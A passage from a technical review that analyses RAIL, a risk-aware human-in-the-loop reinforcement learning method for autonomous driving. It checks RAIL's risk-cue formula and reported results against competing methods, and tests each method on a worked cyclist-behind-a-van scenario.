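| Predictive Preference Learning | Less, person sees predicted path | No | Partly | Only a path for the supervisor |
| HiL-OBC | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
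| Practice in scenes rebuilt from takeovers | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Corrections shifted earlier | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger car could measure its own uncertainty but didn't act on the measurement.

"Reactive" fairly describes most of the supervisors but not most of the learning. In HACO, the person waits for danger and the car drives without checking for risk, but a takeover also changes what the car learns about earlier steps. The criticism is most accurate for methods that only copy what the person does during takeovers, and those methods were already several years old when Wasif and colleagues wrote.

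### How RAIL measures risk

RAIL puts a risk estimate into the car. At each step it calculates three warning signs, or cues, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- The curvature cue compares the bend the car planned to follow with the one it is actually following. A large difference could mean a fault in the steering.
- The collision cue is exp(−T/τ), where T is the time to collision at the present closing speed and τ sets how quickly the cue fades with time.
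- The sensor cue measures how far the car's 72 distance readings differ from those in normal driving.

The combined score is

risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3 · r_curve)(1 − 0.4 · r_collision)(1 − 0.3 · r_sensor).

If each term in brackets is the chance that one cue gives no warning, and the cues are independent, the product is the chance that no cue gives a warning. Subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance of at least one warning. Protection starts when the score is above 0.3.

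| Curvature | Collision | Sensor | Score | Protection starts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | No |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.30 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.32 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | Yes |

Only the collision cue can start the protection alone, and only when it is above 0.75. Each of the other two cues reaches the threshold at its maximum but doesn't exceed it. A slight warning from another cue would then be enough, since a curvature cue of 1 and a collision cue of 0.05 give a score of 0.31.

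Wasif and colleagues also tried weighting the cues equally. Each cue could then reach 0.33, enough to trigger the protection by itself if the threshold stayed at 0.3. The car's average speed fell from 22.8 to 20.4 km/h and its success rate from 85% to 81%, possibly because the protection interfered too often.

The printed formula for the curvature cue can't be quite right. It uses the function σ from the preference loss, and σ(0) is 0.5, so a car following its plan perfectly would still get a cue of 0.5. The combined score could then never fall below 0.15. Wasif and colleagues report an average of 0.15, which would require practically every score to be at that minimum. Their software presumably uses a shifted version.

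### Choosing and blending a protection

When the score is above the threshold, RAIL picks from a small set of protective changes, such as limiting the steering, adding braking or capping the speed. Each change has three weights, one per cue. RAIL multiplies each cue by its weight and adds up the results. The higher a change's total, the more likely RAIL is to choose it.

Suppose the cues are 0.1 for curvature, 0.8 for collision and 0.1 for the sensors. The other numbers are invented too.

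| Protection | Its numbers | Total | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit steering | 3, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 9% |
| Add braking | 0, 3, 0 | 2.4 | 73% |
| Cap speed | 0, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 18% |

RAIL then blends the protected action with the policy's own, using the same weighted average as shared control. It smooths the score over time and limits sudden changes, which prevents jerky driving but slightly slows the response. The person can override the result at any time.

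If nobody takes over within a set period, RAIL counts the choice as a success, minus a small penalty for how much the protection changed the action. It then becomes more likely to choose that protection when similar cues appear. Takeovers are a sensible signal to use, but a noisy one. If people rarely take over, most choices will count as successes whether or not they prevented anything.

RAIL also trains the driving policy. It penalises safety violations, takeovers and high risk scores, and it replays risky moments and takeovers more often. The penalty for high risk scores is a useful addition because it lets the car learn from near misses in which the supervisor did not intervene. But unlike HACO, RAIL has no term that prefers the human's action to the one the car proposed, so in that respect it learns less from a takeover.

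### Whether the cues anticipate anything

The curvature and sensor cues reflect current conditions, so they can reveal a fault before it causes a crash, but only after the fault has begun. The collision cue predicts a collision by assuming that the gap between the car and the object in its path keeps shrinking at the current rate.

How early the cue responds depends on τ, whose value Wasif and colleagues don't give. If τ is three seconds, the cue rises above 0.75 when less than 0.86 seconds remain before a collision. At RAIL's average speed of 22.8 km/h, that is about 5.5 metres from a stationary object. The simulated car needs 5 metres to stop at its maximum braking of 4 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the protection would start 12 metres from the object, but the car would need 24 metres to stop.

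By this measure the protective layer is reactive too, although it reacts faster than a person could. The better reason to call RAIL anticipatory is its training. High scores are penalised, so the policy can learn through the value function to avoid actions that tend to lead to them. HACO learns to avoid takeovers in the same way.

### The evidence for RAIL

The table shows the results that Wasif and colleagues report for RAIL and its two closest competitors. The ± figures are standard deviations.

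| | HACO | HAIM-DRL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive: test success | 83% ± 7 | 85% ± 3 | 85% ± 7 |
| MetaDrive: violations per test drive | 0.78 ± 0.85 | 0.76 ± 0.28 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |
| MetaDrive: violations in training | 30.1 ± 10.9 | 29.8 ± 10.3 | 29.1 ± 11.4 |
| MetaDrive: disturbance rate | 0.038 | 0.0023 | 0.0027 |
| CARLA: test success | 35% | 38% | 41% |
| CARLA: safety violations | 12.14 | 11.25 | 12.38 |

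In MetaDrive, the differences in success and safety are far smaller than the variation between runs. In CARLA, RAIL succeeded slightly more often than the other two but had slightly more violations, and the results include no measure of spread.

The disturbance rates are hard to compare because Huang and colleagues report HAIM-DRL's rate as 0.0023 in one table and 0.023 in another, and describe it as around 0.02 during training. If 0.023 is correct, RAIL disturbs traffic much less than HAIM-DRL, and HACO's rate is less than twice HAIM-DRL's, rather than 16 times as high.

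The baselines are also a problem. The results for CPO, a safe reinforcement learning method, are identical to those in Li and colleagues' 2022 paper, including a test return of 194.06 with a standard deviation of 108.86. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree to two decimal places. Nearly all the other baseline results, including those for CARLA, match Huang and colleagues' results.

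Wasif and colleagues probably reprinted these figures, which is common practice, but they also say that every baseline used the same observations, seeds and training budget as RAIL. RAIL's car has 72 distance readings, whereas the cars in the two earlier papers had 240, so the comparison may reflect differences in the set-up as well as in the methods.

When the researchers simulated faults in the controls and sensors, RAIL's car reached its destination more often than cars using the competing methods, with fewer crashes and fewer takeovers. This is the paper's best evidence, and it supports the protective layer. That layer also seems to stay on during ordinary tests, while HACO and HAIM-DRL drive unaided in theirs.

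The ablation results also support this. Removing the collision cue cut success from 85% to 67%, though this may overstate the cue's importance, because the two remaining cues can't start the protection on their own unless their weights are raised. Using fixed protections instead of learned choices cut success to 79%. Removing the penalty for using the protection cut it to 74% and slowed the car to 16.6 km/h.

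Wasif and colleagues didn't test RAIL without its takeover penalty or without its extra replay of takeovers. Their experiments therefore can't show that RAIL learns more from a takeover than earlier methods do, although they criticise those methods for learning too little from takeovers.

### A cyclist behind a van

A difficult case shows what each method can learn. A car drives towards a parked van at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A cyclist comes out from behind the van when the car is 20 metres away. The safety driver takes a second to react, by which time the car is 10 metres away. The driver then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, and the car stops with just under 4 metres to spare.

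A careful driver would have slowed down before the cyclist appeared, because the van was blocking the view. At 36 km/h, the crash is locally avoidable. At 50 km/h, the car covers 14 metres while the driver reacts and needs another 12 to stop, so it hits the cyclist. A takeover that starts only after the cyclist appears can't prevent that unless the driver reacts much faster or swerves.

HG-DAgger learns from this takeover to brake hard when a cyclist is ten metres away. Predictive Preference Learning also applies the preference for braking to the next few tenths of a second, when the car would be even closer to the cyclist. Its display of the predicted path wouldn't have prompted an earlier takeover either, because the path past the van looked clear.

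Ren and colleagues' method can do better. If it shifts the braking one second earlier, the car learns to brake as soon as the cyclist is visible, without the human's delay in reacting. They found a similar improvement in a simulated test with a pedestrian. The original model braked at only about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained one braked earlier, reached about 3.8 and slowed almost to a stop. The car is still responding to someone it can see, although they call this proactive driving.

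A shift of 2.5 seconds would start the braking before the cyclist appears. The scorer would then have to score braking above driving on when the sensors show only a parked van. It was probably trained on many examples of cars passing vans without incident, so it would likely give braking the lower score.

RAIL's cues are all low until the cyclist appears. With τ at three seconds, the score is 0.21 at 20 metres and 0.29 at 10 metres, so the person brakes before the protection starts. With τ at six seconds, protection starts at about 17 metres, well before the person reacts. RAIL does not slow down for the van in either case.

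HACO can in principle connect the takeover with the van. If the car was accelerating when the person braked, the cost is 2, and HACO assigns about 1.6 of it to the action two seconds earlier, when only the van was in view. But if one van in a hundred hides a cyclist, the average cost of approaching a van at speed is only about 0.016. The car may learn very little about vans from a single takeover. With Proxy Value Propagation, it could even learn the wrong lesson, because the +1 for the human's braking also raises the value of the fast approach.

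The lesson is much easier to learn if the supervisor takes over and slows down on reaching the van, before any cyclist is visible. Even HG-DAgger can copy this behaviour. But DRARL, which looks for unusual behaviour by other road users to explain a takeover, would find none and discard the example.
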